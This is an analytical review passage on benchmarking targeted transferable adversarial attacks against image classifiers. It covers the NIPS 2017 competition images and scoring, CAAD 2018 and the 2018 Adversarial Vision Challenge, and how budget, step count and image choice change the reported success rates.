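Kurakin and colleagues, who organised the competition, wanted a task that was large and hard enough to be interesting, and familiar enough for entrants to reuse existing classifiers. They also wanted new images, so that nobody had already tuned a method to them. The organisers therefore used ImageNet's labels but collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 of these images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

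The images therefore share ImageNet's labels without belonging to ImageNet, which is why many papers call them "ImageNet-compatible". Others are less accurate, such as *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which describes them as 1,000 images selected from ImageNet. Readers might then suspect that the networks had seen the test images in training. The organisers chose new images to avoid that overlap.

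### The fields and the target labels

The organisers' instructions for their development toolkit, reproduced in the code repository *targeted adversarial training*, specify PNG images of 299 by 299 pixels. A targeted attack also receives a file that pairs each image's file name with a target class. Kaggle hosted the competition, and one of its co-founders, Ben Hamner, wrote a starter notebook, *Getting Started with the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Learning Challenges* (2017), that loads the data from two tables. One table lists each image's identifier, true label and target class (ImageId, TrueLabel and TargetClass), and the other gives the name of each numbered class.

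The class numbering can cause mistakes. The notebook's Inception v3 network has 1,001 outputs, the first reserved for "background", and the table's numbers refer to positions among those 1,001. Most later networks have 1,000 outputs, numbered from 0 to 999, so a researcher using them has to subtract 1 from every label. Forgetting this would make nearly every clean photograph look misclassified, which is easy to notice. The targeted rate would still look normal, because the attack and the test would both use the next class in the list.

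The organisers' descriptions don't explain how they assigned the targets. Kurakin and colleagues define the target only as the "chosen target label" for each image, and neither the toolkit instructions nor Hamner's public notebook, *NIPS 2017*, gives a rule. The notebook displays 16 images with their targets, including a library paired with "safety pin", a geyser with "pug" and a grand piano with "mailbox". None of these targets is closely related to the true label, so the organisers evidently did not use the classifier's second most likely class. They could have drawn the targets at random, used the least likely class or picked unrelated labels by hand.

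The rule matters because low-ranked targets are harder to reach, as the rank experiments showed. Classifying the clean images and looking up the rank of each target would narrow down the rule. A mean rank near 500 would suggest a random draw, and one near 1,000 would suggest the least-likely class.

### Why researchers adopted it

The set is convenient because it comes with target labels and takes little compute to attack. The organisers also published the toolkit in CleverHans, Google's library of attack code, according to the competitor's repository *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*. A 300-step attack on one source model needs 300,000 gradients for the set's 1,000 images, compared with 15 million for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

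Later groups had a reason to use the same images because they could compare their results with earlier ones. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes the set as widely used, and uses it for untargeted and targeted attacks on eight networks. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses the 1,000 images and their supplied targets with four networks, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks* tests adversarial images made with six source models against 24 victim models, and Zeng and colleagues were still using the set in 2025.

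Papers that use the same images can still run different tests. The 2021 paper ran its targeted attacks for 20 steps and the 2022 paper for 300. The pixels may also differ, because *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks* shrinks the images from 299 to 224 pixels a side. A comparison between papers needs the same targets, budget, steps, image size and models, but the dataset supplies only the targets and the original photographs.

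### What the construction does to the rates

The labelling method favours photographs that are easy for classifiers. A classifier proposed each label and a person checked it, so a photograph that the classifier got wrong should not have kept the wrong label. Consistent with this, Inception v3 classified all 16 of the notebook's examples correctly, although it mislabels about 22% of ordinary validation photographs. At that error rate, it would classify all 16 correctly only about 2% of the time ($0.78^{16} \approx 0.019$).

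When a network misclassifies fewer clean images, its untargeted success rate has a lower baseline and depends more on the attack. But only the classifier that supplied the labels is guaranteed to classify every clean image correctly. Other networks misclassify some of them, and a study that keeps those images counts the mistakes as successful attacks. *AdvHaze* (2021), which tests an attack that adds artificial haze, divides the number of misclassified images by the total number, so any image that the victim network already misclassified would raise the rate.

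Fixing a target for each image keeps the choice of target from favouring one attack over another, and can also make a small difference more informative. Suppose one attack hits the target on 300 of the 1,000 images and another on 330. If the second attack hits all of the first one's 300 and 30 more, it is almost certainly better on images of this kind. If the two attacks' successes are independent, about 201 hits belong only to the first and 231 only to the second, and a gap of 30 could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two rates, but they could if it also listed the successful images.

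The set tests only one target per photograph, or 1,000 of the 999,000 possible photograph-target pairs. Every paper that uses the supplied labels tests the same 1,000 pairs, so agreement among ten such papers is weak evidence about the other pairs.

Overfitting is also a risk. The organisers tried to avoid it by releasing the development images for tuning and keeping the final images secret for testing. Researchers now use the development images for both, so a loss or layer that looks best on these 1,000 images may have a smaller advantage on others. Testing the finished attack on photographs not used to develop it would measure any drop.

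### Validation images instead

Researchers who want more images usually turn to ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs of each class. The full set of 50,000 covers every class equally and makes sampling error very small, but it includes images that the victim model misclassifies even without an attack.

Many studies therefore keep only photographs that all of their networks classify correctly, as Liu and colleagues did with five networks. The number of photographs left depends on which networks are in the study. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept the 19,025 photographs described earlier, 38% of the validation set, which all seven of their networks classified correctly. One of the seven was AlexNet, which is old and relatively inaccurate. Removing it would let in harder photographs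 and could change the transfer rates between the other six networks, even with the same attack.

The competition images avoid this problem because their selection does not depend on which networks a later study uses. A study that filters them again for its own networks brings the problem back.

### How much the choice of images changes the rate

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the choice of photographs. They attacked all 19,025 photographs with projected gradient descent and the momentum attack, both with a budget of 38, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of different networks, they recorded whether the victim gave any wrong label.

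Many photographs that all seven networks classify correctly were still fragile. The researchers added random noise or shifted the brightness of the whole image, also by at most 38, and tried several versions of each change, none of which used a gradient. At least one network changed its prediction for 9,615 photographs, about half of the set. Adversarial images built from these fragile photographs transferred much more often than those built from the rest.

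A measure of the network's uncertainty predicts part of this difference. For each photograph, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest. This ratio ranges from near zero, when one label is much more probable than any other, to near one, when the top two are almost tied. Its correlation with the number of successful transfers was 0.58 for projected gradient descent, 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.42 for the momentum attack. The table shows the untargeted success rate (%) for adversarial images built on a large vision transformer and tested on AlexNet, with the photographs grouped by this ratio. Each figure is the average over 10,000 random draws of 1,000 photographs.

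| Photographs | Projected gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth with the lowest ratio | 1.7 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| Quarter with the lowest ratio | 4.7 | 0.2 | 83.2 |
| All 19,025 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 94.2 |
| Quarter with the highest ratio | 75.1 | 41.5 | 97.5 |
| Tenth with the highest ratio | 88.2 | 62.4 | 98.9 |

The same attack on the same pair of networks can therefore score 1.7% or 88.2%, depending on the images. Projected gradient descent on the easiest tenth of the images beats the momentum attack on the hardest tenth, although it is far weaker whenever both are tested on the same set. A reader who compares results from papers that used different images could rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

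These groups are extreme by design. The researchers also drew 1,000 photographs at random from the full set, 10,000 times, and found that the highest and lowest rates for a pair of networks could differ by as much as 12.5 points. This gap overstates how much two random sets typically differ, because it compares the most extreme of 10,000 draws. For the 34.2% in the table, the rate on a random set of 1,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so two such sets would differ by more than about 4 points only one time in 20. The extremes of 10,000 draws should lie about 11 points apart, close to the reported range of 28.1% to 40.4%. For Carlini–Wagner, sampling should produce a gap of about 8 points around an average of 12.5%, but the reported range is 6.1% to 18.2%, so something other than random sampling may have affected those figures.

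Dropping the photographs with the highest and lowest ratios reduced the largest gap from 12.5 to 7.6 points. This makes results from different random samples more alike, but it also excludes the clearest and most ambiguous photographs, which an attacker may well face.

These rates are higher than an attacker without access to the victim could expect, because Ozbulak and colleagues checked the image against the other six networks at every step and kept the smallest change that worked. They also aimed each attack at a randomly chosen class and drew another if the attack failed, for up to five attempts per photograph. A later study by Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues reused these images and found that 71.1% of the victims' errors fell on labels already in their top five. Because the classes were drawn at random, this was not the result of deliberately aiming at highly ranked labels, although the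 repeated draws may have favoured easier ones.

The comparison of easy and hard photographs covers only untargeted transfer, and the effect on targeted transfer may be smaller. When the top two labels are almost tied, a small perturbation can replace the true label with the runner-up, but the score of a target ranked 500th still has to rise above both. The earlier comparison of ten-class and all-class photographs for Naseer and colleagues' attack measured targeted rates and found only a small difference. But it selected photographs by class, not by difficulty, so it does not show how much choosing easy photographs could raise a targeted rate.

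### The objections in SCOOTER

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) describe a method for testing whether people notice that an image has been altered. They study unrestricted attacks, which may change an object's colour or texture without a limit on how much each pixel changes. Researchers in this area mostly use sets like the competition images, but Fazlija and colleagues chose their own photographs from ImageNet by hand. They object that some competition images are altered or watermarked, that classifiers do not reliably label the clean images correctly, and that the image sizes are standardised.

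The objection to altered and watermarked images matters most when people judge whether an image has been modified. They may call a clean photograph modified if it already looks edited, which makes it a poor reference for judging the attacked version. A targeted success rate, however, depends only on the network's answer. The watermark is present before and after the attack, so it should affect this rate only if it makes the network less confident in its classification of the photograph.

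Unreliable classification is a serious problem for untargeted rates. Fazlija and colleagues point out that if the network already mislabels an image, an attacker could claim success without changing it. They also exclude photographs with several correct labels, because an attacker could push the network from one correct answer to another. Neither problem adds many targeted hits when targets are random, since ordinary mistakes rarely match the assigned target. An ambiguous photograph would add a false hit only if it also showed the target object, and few photographs of libraries, for example, show a prominent safety pin. Ambiguous photographs may still be easier to attack, as the untargeted results of Ozbulak and colleagues suggest.

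Image size can affect the targeted rate. The competition images are 299 pixels on each side, but many networks take 224-pixel inputs. Shrinking an adversarial image to fit the victim network blurs the perturbation, and Su and colleagues found that resizing weakens adversarial images considerably. Shrinking the clean photograph before the attack avoids this loss, but the attack then works on different pixels than it would at 299. Two papers can therefore report different targeted rates for the same attack on the same 1,000 photographs, and readers can account for the difference only if both papers state when the images were resized.

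## What the competition's targeted scores measured

The best targeted attack in the 2017 competition scored 0.402, on a scale where 1 means that every defence output the target class for every image. If that score is read as a transfer rate, it is about 25 times the 1.6% that Liu and colleagues had measured for single source models with larger distortions. But the top three teams all found little or no targeted transfer in their own tests. Their high scores came mostly from guessing which public networks the defenders would use and attacking those networks directly.

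### How the organisers ran the targeted track

Entrants submitted attacks and defences as programs. A targeted attack received 100 images at a time, with a target class for each image and a perturbation budget for the batch. It had 500 seconds to produce the altered images and could not query any defence. When the time ran out, the organisers stopped the program and gave it the next batch, and any unfinished images counted as misses. Defences received images and returned labels.

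The final round used the 5,000 secret images, split into 50 batches. For each batch the organisers drew $\varepsilon$ at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 and gave every attack the same value. They clipped the returned images to that budget, so no attack could gain by exceeding it, and then ran the defences on them. With 156 attacks and 107 defences, this required up to 834,600 runs of a defence on a batch, which helps to explain the time limit.

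An attack earned one point each time a defence output the target class. Kurakin and colleagues define the score of a targeted attack $a$ as

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k\big]$$

Here $I_k$ is the $k$-th image, $t_k$ its target class, $N$ the number of images and $D$ the set of scored defences. A defence entered $D$ only if it labelled every image it received, so that attackers neither gained nor lost by making a defence crash. The inner sum, divided by $N$, is the targeted success rate $T$ on one defence. The score is the unweighted average of $T$ over all scored defences, so an unmodified public network counts as much as an elaborate new defence.

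The score also averages over the four budgets, whose mean is 10, so it is not comparable with a rate measured at $\varepsilon = 16$. It varies slightly with the random draw of budgets for the 50 batches. For example, if an attack hit 25%, 40%, 45% and 50% of its targets at the four budgets (invented figures), a new draw would typically change its score by about 1.3 percentage points. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) re-ran the winning untargeted attack and attributes the difference between its results and the official ones to this randomness.

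### The scores

The final round had 65 targeted attacks, 91 untargeted attacks and 107 defences. The table lists the top five targeted attacks and the organisers' best baseline, an ordinary iterative attack on the target class, which ranked 24th. The last column shows the hits divided by 5,000, which is the number of defences the attack would have to fool on every image to earn the same score.

| Team | Score | Hits | Equivalent number of defences |
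|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 0.402 | 211,161 | 42.2 |
| Sangxia | 0.369 | 193,606 | 38.7 |
| FatFingers | 0.368 | 193,215 | 38.6 |
| Anil Thomas | 0.365 | 191,390 | 38.3 |
| WNP | 0.348 | 182,666 | 36.5 |
| Best baseline | 0.200 | 104,881 | 21.0 |

Dividing the hits by the unrounded score gives the number of image-defence pairs. For the winner this is 211,161 / 0.402211, or 525,000. With 5,000 images, that makes 105 defences, so two of the 107 did not count. The same division for the defence track gives 725,000 pairs, so the organisers scored the defences on 145 of the 156 attacks.

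In the untargeted track the best score was 0.782, again from TSAIL, and the best baseline scored 0.346. The winning targeted score is about half the winning untargeted one. In the single-source experiments of Liu and colleagues, the targeted rate was about a fiftieth of the untargeted rate (1.6% against 80%). Methods had improved by 2017, but not by enough to explain the difference between these ratios. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) reported an average targeted rate of 29.1% against six networks from one source model, and presented it as a large improvement on the best gradient-based attacks.

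Kurakin and colleagues also computed worst-case scores, the lowest score that an attack had against any single defence. The best worst-case score was 0.341 in the untargeted track, but every attack in the targeted track had a worst-case score of 0. Each of the 65 targeted attacks faced at least one defence that never output the target class on any of the 5,000 images. A strong defence can easily produce this result. If a defence mislabels 5% of the images and its errors are unrelated to the targets, the expected number of accidental hits in 5,000 images is only about 0.25. The organisers considered the worst-case score of little use for targeted attacks, and it depends entirely on the hardest of the 105 defences. Still, it shows that no attack transferred to all of them, even at a low rate.

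### What the top three teams found

In both attack tracks, TSAIL, the team of Dong and colleagues, used the momentum attack described earlier. For the untargeted track, they attacked eight networks at once for 10 steps, expecting the images to fool other networks too. For the targeted track, they observed no transfer, so they chose several commonly used networks and spent the time on making those predict the target class.

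They prepared two versions of the targeted attack. At budgets below 8, it took 40 steps against the ordinary Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet-v2 that its developers had trained partly on adversarial images from other networks to make it more robust. At larger budgets, it took 20 steps against five networks. The same two networks had 8/11 of the weight between them, and three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 shared the rest. The only budget below 8 that the organisers drew was 4, so the first version ran on about a quarter of the batches. The first version computed 80 gradients per image and the second computed 100. The attack took a median of 392 of the 500 seconds allowed per batch, which left little time to add networks without cutting steps.

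The targeted attack's steps also differed from those of the untargeted attack, which moved every pixel value by the same amount. The targeted attack divided each new gradient by its standard deviation and added it to the running sum, then rounded the sum and limited it to whole numbers from −2 to 2. A pixel value could therefore move by zero, one or two units, depending on the size of its sum.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, made his untargeted attack more transferable by computing the gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image. When he tried this with target classes, success fell severely even on the networks under attack. The networks typically still misclassified the images, but not as the target class. He left the distortions out of his final targeted attack, which he judged to transfer poorly.

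The third team, FatFingers, measured targeted transfer directly. They built adversarial images on ten networks, one at a time, with 10 steps, and tested 1,000 of the images on each network. The attacks generally succeeded on the network they were built on, even if it was adversarially trained. On the other networks, they lowered accuracy but almost never hit the target. FatFingers concluded that an attacker should combine as many known networks as possible, and looked for a better way to combine them.

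Liu and colleagues had averaged the probabilities of the $M$ source models, whereas FatFingers averaged the models' separate losses. By Jensen's inequality, the second loss is never smaller than the first:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(t\mid x)\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_i(t\mid x)$$

In the earlier example, where three networks are certain of the target and a fourth resists, the left side is 0.29. If the fourth gives the target a probability of 0.001, the right side is 1.73, so fooling that network lowers the right side about six times as much as the left. In their tests, attacks using the averaged loss hit more targets at any given number of steps. They also found that adversarially trained networks took far more steps to fool than ordinary ones, so their attack could drop a network from the calculation once its loss was small enough and spend the remaining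 time on the others.

### Two averages in one score

Suppose an attacker used a set of source models, and a share $w$ of the scored defences contained at least one of them. Let $h_A$ be the attack's average hit rate on those defences and $h_B$ its average hit rate on the rest. The score is then

$$S = w\,h_A + (1-w)\,h_B$$

Only $h_B$ is a transfer rate between different models. The rate $h_A$ measures how well the attack works on networks whose gradients the attacker had, once the defender has added any protection.

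Here is an invented split. Of the 105 defences, 45 contain an attacked network and output the target on 90% of the images, while the other 60 do so on 3%. The score is

$$S = \frac{45 \times 0.90 + 60 \times 0.03}{105} = \frac{40.5 + 1.8}{105} = 0.403$$

This nearly equals the winning score, although the transfer rate is only 3% and about 4% of the hits come from transfer. In another invented split, with much more transfer, 25 defences contain an attacked network, again with 90% hits, and the other 80 have a transfer rate of 25%. That gives almost the same score, 0.405. The score alone is enough to prove that some transfer occurred only if at most 42 of the 105 defences contained an attacked network, because fooling 42 defences on every image would give only 0.400.

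The teams' own tests support the first split. Dong and colleagues also ran a targeted test in which they attacked six networks and tested the images on a held-out seventh. Even at a budget of 48, three times the competition's maximum, the seventh network output the target for 11% to 18% of the images if it was ordinarily trained, and for less than 1% if it was adversarially trained. The rates would probably be lower at budgets of 4 to 16.

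The baseline's score of 0.200 also seems more likely to reflect the share of defences that resembled its source model than transfer to other networks. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a report by the winners of a follow-up competition, states that the organisers' example attacks used Inception v3. If the baseline attacked only that network and its examples hardly transferred, about a fifth of the defences must have closely matched Inception v3's outputs. This is a guess, because the score table does not name the baseline's source model.

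### Defences that contained an attacked network

Using an attacked network did not by itself make a defence easy to hit, since at least three of the top four defences relied on networks that TSAIL had attacked. The winning defence, also from TSAIL, passed each image through a trained filter and then averaged the outputs of four public networks (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*). Two of the four were adversarially trained networks included in the team's own targeted attack. The second-placed defence randomly resized and padded the image before passing it to the same Inception-ResNet-v2 that the targeted attack weighted heavily. The fourth smoothed the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, and then used only adversarially trained networks.

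Sharma and colleagues re-ran TSAIL's targeted attack against the first two of these defences, using the 1,000 development images, 10 steps and the larger budget allowed in 2018. The attack hit the target on 87.4% of images on the bare Inception-ResNet-v2, on 0.05% when random resizing and padding were placed in front of the same network, and on 0% against the winning defence. Both defences contain an attacked network, yet the attack did as poorly on them as on unknown networks. $h_A$ is therefore an average over very different cases, and most of its hits must have come from defences with little or no protection.

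The untargeted score has the same mixture, but it matters less because the defences are less effective against untargeted images. In the same tests, a version of TSAIL's untargeted attack caused errors on 69.9% of images with the winning defence and 71.5% with the second-placed one. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* reports an average of 66.4% for the winning untargeted attack on the top three defences and three public networks that the attack had used as sources.

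No published breakdown is detailed enough to determine $w$, $h_A$ and $h_B$. Kurakin and colleagues give each attack one total over all defences and budgets, and they do not group the defences by the networks they contain. A table of hits for each pair of attack and defence, with a list of each defence's networks, would let us separate the two averages. Such a table probably existed, since Kurakin and colleagues mention that a third party re-ranked the untargeted attacks with a method similar to PageRank, which needs results for individual pairs.

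The score did measure something useful to an attacker. Defenders often start from the same few downloadable networks, and an attacker who guesses them correctly can succeed without transfer to an unfamiliar one. The organisers scored submissions in three development rounds before the final, so a team could in principle have tried different source models in successive rounds and kept the ones that scored best. The score of 0.402 therefore combines attack strength with knowledge of what defenders were likely to submit.

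### CAAD 2018

The CAAD 2018 competition kept nearly the same rules, and entrants could start from the 2017 code. Its organisers fixed the budget at 32 instead of drawing it from 4 to 16. They also cut the time limit from an average of 5 seconds per image to 1 second, on a faster graphics processor. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, estimate that attacks had to run nearly five times as fast. The shorter limit cut the 2017 targeted attack from 20 steps to 10.

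They found that the doubled budget did not make TSAIL's attack transfer, and they tried two changes. Random preprocessing resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient is computed, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. Gradient smoothing blurs the gradient with a Gaussian filter before the step, which spreads each pixel's gradient over its neighbours. The table gives the targeted success rates (%) at 10 steps. The first two networks are the attacker's sources, NASNet is an ordinary network that the attacker did not use, and the last two columns are the top defences of 2017.

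| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet | Winning defence | Second-placed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's attack | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 |
| With random preprocessing | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 |
| With gradient smoothing | 99.8 | 82.4 | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 |
| With both | 98.1 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Only the NASNet column measures transfer to a network outside the ensemble. TSAIL's attack is at chance there. Smoothing raises the rate to 29.6%, and the two changes together raise it to 45.9%. The results for the second-placed defence are harder to interpret, because the attack uses the same random preprocessing and the attacker also had the defence's underlying network. A single run on 1,000 images would give rates in multiples of 0.1%, but some of the reported rates are not, so they may be averages of several runs.

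Sharma and colleagues do not know why smoothing works so well. It failed against their own two strongest defences, one that kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value and one that deleted random pixels. The best 10-step attack hit the target on 0.15% of images against the first and 0.10% against the second. These defences also mislabelled 10.7% and 22.2% of the clean images, respectively.

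Time was the main obstacle for random preprocessing alone. It reached 42.5% on NASNet with 100 steps and 71.5% with 1,000, whereas TSAIL's attack was still at 0.52% after 1,000. Neither 100 nor 1,000 steps was possible under either year's rules.

CAAD's evidence on targeted transfer comes from this NASNet test, not from the official ranking. The winning submission combined smoothing with random preprocessing on half of the steps, and used the five publicly released adversarially trained networks as source models. Sharma and colleagues left out the ordinary Inception v3 because they thought defenders were unlikely to use it. They still chose source models by guessing which models defenders would use, so a score from that competition would mix direct hits on the source models with transfer to other models, as the 2017 score does.

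### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The organisers of the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge changed the task by letting attacks query the models. An attack could send each model up to 1,000 inputs of its choice per image and received only the predicted labels. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) point out that the 2017 attacks could not query the models and so had to produce generic images that would work against as many of them as possible. They argue that such images are much easier to defend against than an attack made for one model.

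The competition also used different images, which were 64 pixels on a side and which the models sorted into the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. An accidental hit is five times as likely with 200 classes as with 1,000.

An attack had to find the smallest change that made the model output the target class, with no fixed budget. The organisers measured the change by its $L_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values. They ran each attack against the five best models and scored it by the median distance over all pairs of image and model, not by a success rate. If an attack failed on a pair, they used the distance of a uniform grey image instead. With 200 images there were 1,000 pairs, and an attack that failed on 400 of them could still get a good score, because the median depends on the middle of the list. The same failures would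 have lowered the 2017 score by 40 points.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, who came second in the targeted track, show in *Guessing Smart* (2018) how an attacker can use queries instead of relying on transfer. Their attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, moves it towards the original in small random steps, and keeps a step only if the model still outputs the target. The image therefore has the target label throughout, and the challenge is to get it as close as possible to the original within 1,000 queries.

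The basic version of this attack reached a median distance of 20.2 against the five best models. Drawing the random steps from smooth, low-frequency patterns reduced it to 15.1, and steering them with gradients from the attacker's own networks reduced it to 9.5. The last reduction, 37%, came from transfer. If the distances are on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, as in the paper's ImageNet tests, 9.5 corresponds to an RMSD of about 22. In that case, even with queries, half of the pairs needed a larger change than the 2017 limit of 16 allowed. Because these models had best resisted attack, an ordinary network would require a smaller change.

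According to Brunner and colleagues, most winning attackers used iterative transfer attacks built on large ensembles of adversarially trained networks. Their success does not give a transfer rate, because an attacker who can query the model may test many candidates and submit only the one that works. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the organisers scored models in the final competition against the five best untargeted attacks, so the defence scores do not measure robustness to targeted attacks.

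Brunner and colleagues compared the two approaches on full-size ImageNet images with 1,000 classes. They took 1,000 validation photographs, gave each a random target class and attacked Inception v3 using gradients from an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2. An attack succeeded if it produced the target class within an $L_2$ distance equivalent to an RMSD of 12.75.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
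|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative transfer attack | 7% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Query attack with transferred gradients | 4% | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The transfer attack was ahead at 500 queries and slightly behind at 1,000, the challenge's limit. After that it gained almost nothing, because an image that did not transfer early usually never did. Its rate of 7% to 9% is not query-free, since Brunner and colleagues describe such attacks as taking only gradients from the source model and using the victim model's answers along the way.

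## Perturbation size, number of steps and choice of models

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured a targeted rate of 1.6% on images with an RMSD of about 23. Most later studies cap the change to each pixel value at 16, so their RMSD cannot exceed 16 and their mean squared change is at most about half as large ($16^2/23^2 \approx 0.48$). Some later attacks nevertheless hit the target on more than 70% of images, so the size of the change evidently did not cause the low early rates. A control by Liu and colleagues supports this, since raising the RMSD to 31 produced one fewer hit.

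### Halving the budget

The perturbation budget starts to matter once an attack transfers well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares budgets of 8 and 16 for images built on ResNet-50 and aimed at ten fixed classes. The first attack in the table below uses the logit loss and then briefly fine-tunes the image on the source model's internal signals. The second, from Naseer and colleagues, uses a separate trained network, or generator, for each target class. The third uses a single generator for all ten classes. Each cell gives the targeted success rate (%) at a budget of 8, then 16.

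| Victim | Logit loss, fine-tuned | One generator per class | One generator for ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 2.7 / 23.2 | 5.7 / 39.8 | 0.4 / 30.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 44.8 / 78.8 | 38.6 / 79.5 | 8.3 / 67.5 |
| VGG-16 | 44.4 / 75.2 | 44.2 / 75.4 | 10.2 / 57.0 |
| Average | 30.6 / 59.1 | 29.5 / 64.9 | 6.3 / 51.5 |

When the budget is halved, the fine-tuned attack loses 43% of its rate on DenseNet-121 and 88% on Inception v3. The ranking also changes. The generators trained for one class each lead by almost six points at a budget of 16 but trail by one at 8. The paper's explanation is that generators rely on patterns that resemble the target class, and that a smaller budget weakens these patterns most.

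### Does a large budget measure transfer or damage?

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to the usual untargeted test with perturbations of up to 16. They argue that perturbations this large can damage an image's content and so lower the accuracy of many models, even if the models share no weakness. A high untargeted success rate would then be weak evidence of transfer.

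They tested seven attacks on 500 competition images that all their networks classify correctly. The source model was ResNet-50, and the three victims were a recent convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the victims. The last column gives the targeted success rate on the source model, first at a perturbation budget of 16, then at 4.

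| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16 | Untargeted, ε = 4 | Targeted, ε = 16 | Targeted, ε = 4 | Targeted, on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (plain iterative) | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| FAP (image frequencies) | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 73.0 / 94.0 |
| BFA (internal features) | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 27.0 / 23.4 |
| P2FA (internal features) | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.4 / 37.8 |
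| AWT (adjusts source weights) | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 / 0.0 |
| OPS (many altered copies) | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 100.0 / 95.0 |
| MEF (flat regions of the loss) | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 61.8 / 27.2 |

Cutting the perturbation budget from 16 to 4 lowers the best untargeted rate from 71.9% to 14.3%. Targeted transfer is rare at 16 and almost disappears at 4, where OPS hit 4 targets in 1,500 trials and the other six attacks hit none. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend the untargeted test at 4 as the main test and the targeted test at 16 as a check. They consider the targeted test at 4 too strict because nearly every attack scores zero.

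Their case against the large budget rests partly on a second comparison. The plain attack fooled the three victims 6.2% of the time when built on an ordinary ResNet-50, but fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time when built on a Swin-B trained to resist attacks. The budget was 16 in both cases, so the difference must come from the pattern of the change rather than its size. A pattern from a robust network might damage the picture itself, which is the distortion they worry about, or it might exploit features that all the networks share, which is real transfer. Asking people to label the altered images would help to separate the two, since a picture has kept its content if people can still name the object in it.

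This problem affects the targeted rate much less, because damage to the image may hide the true object but will seldom make a model predict the one target class chosen from the other 999.

The near-zero targeted rates are also weak evidence that the attacks fail to transfer, because several of the attacks often failed on their source model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues read the rates as a failure of transfer because many of the attacks still succeed on the source. PGD and OPS do, but at a budget of 4, four of the seven attacks reached the target on fewer than 40% of images even on the source, and AWT never reached it, so there was little or nothing to transfer. All seven attacks also ran for only ten steps, which is too few for a fair test of the stronger ones.

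### What the first 20 steps miss

Until about 2020, most studies of targeted transfer stopped at 20 steps or fewer. Kurakin and colleagues' rule of thumb also gives 20 steps at a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues showed that a targeted attack may need far more steps. They used the 1,000 competition images with the supplied targets, a budget of 16 and a step size of 2, and varied the number of steps and the loss. Every attack in the table below combined momentum, gradient smoothing, and random resizing and padding. Each cell gives the targeted success rate (%) after 20, 100 and 300 steps, and the last row averages all 12 pairs of their four networks.

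| Source → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 6.1 / 9.1 / 9.9 | 8.3 / 19.7 / 22.7 |

The logit loss gives a modest improvement at 20 steps and is more than twice as good at 300. A study that stopped at 20 steps would have measured just over a third of the logit attack's final success rate.

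Their convergence curves also include untargeted attacks, which succeed quickly, while the targeted curves keep rising well past 20 steps. This helps explain how the habit arose, since researchers working on targeted attacks adopted a step count that suited untargeted ones.

With a step size of 2, a pixel value can reach the limit of 16 in eight steps, so the remaining steps mostly rearrange the perturbation within that limit instead of enlarging it. The extra steps make no difference on the source model, where both losses end with equally perfect results. They help on the victim model, where the logit attack gives the target class a much higher confidence and rank than cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy stops improving earlier because its gradient shrinks.

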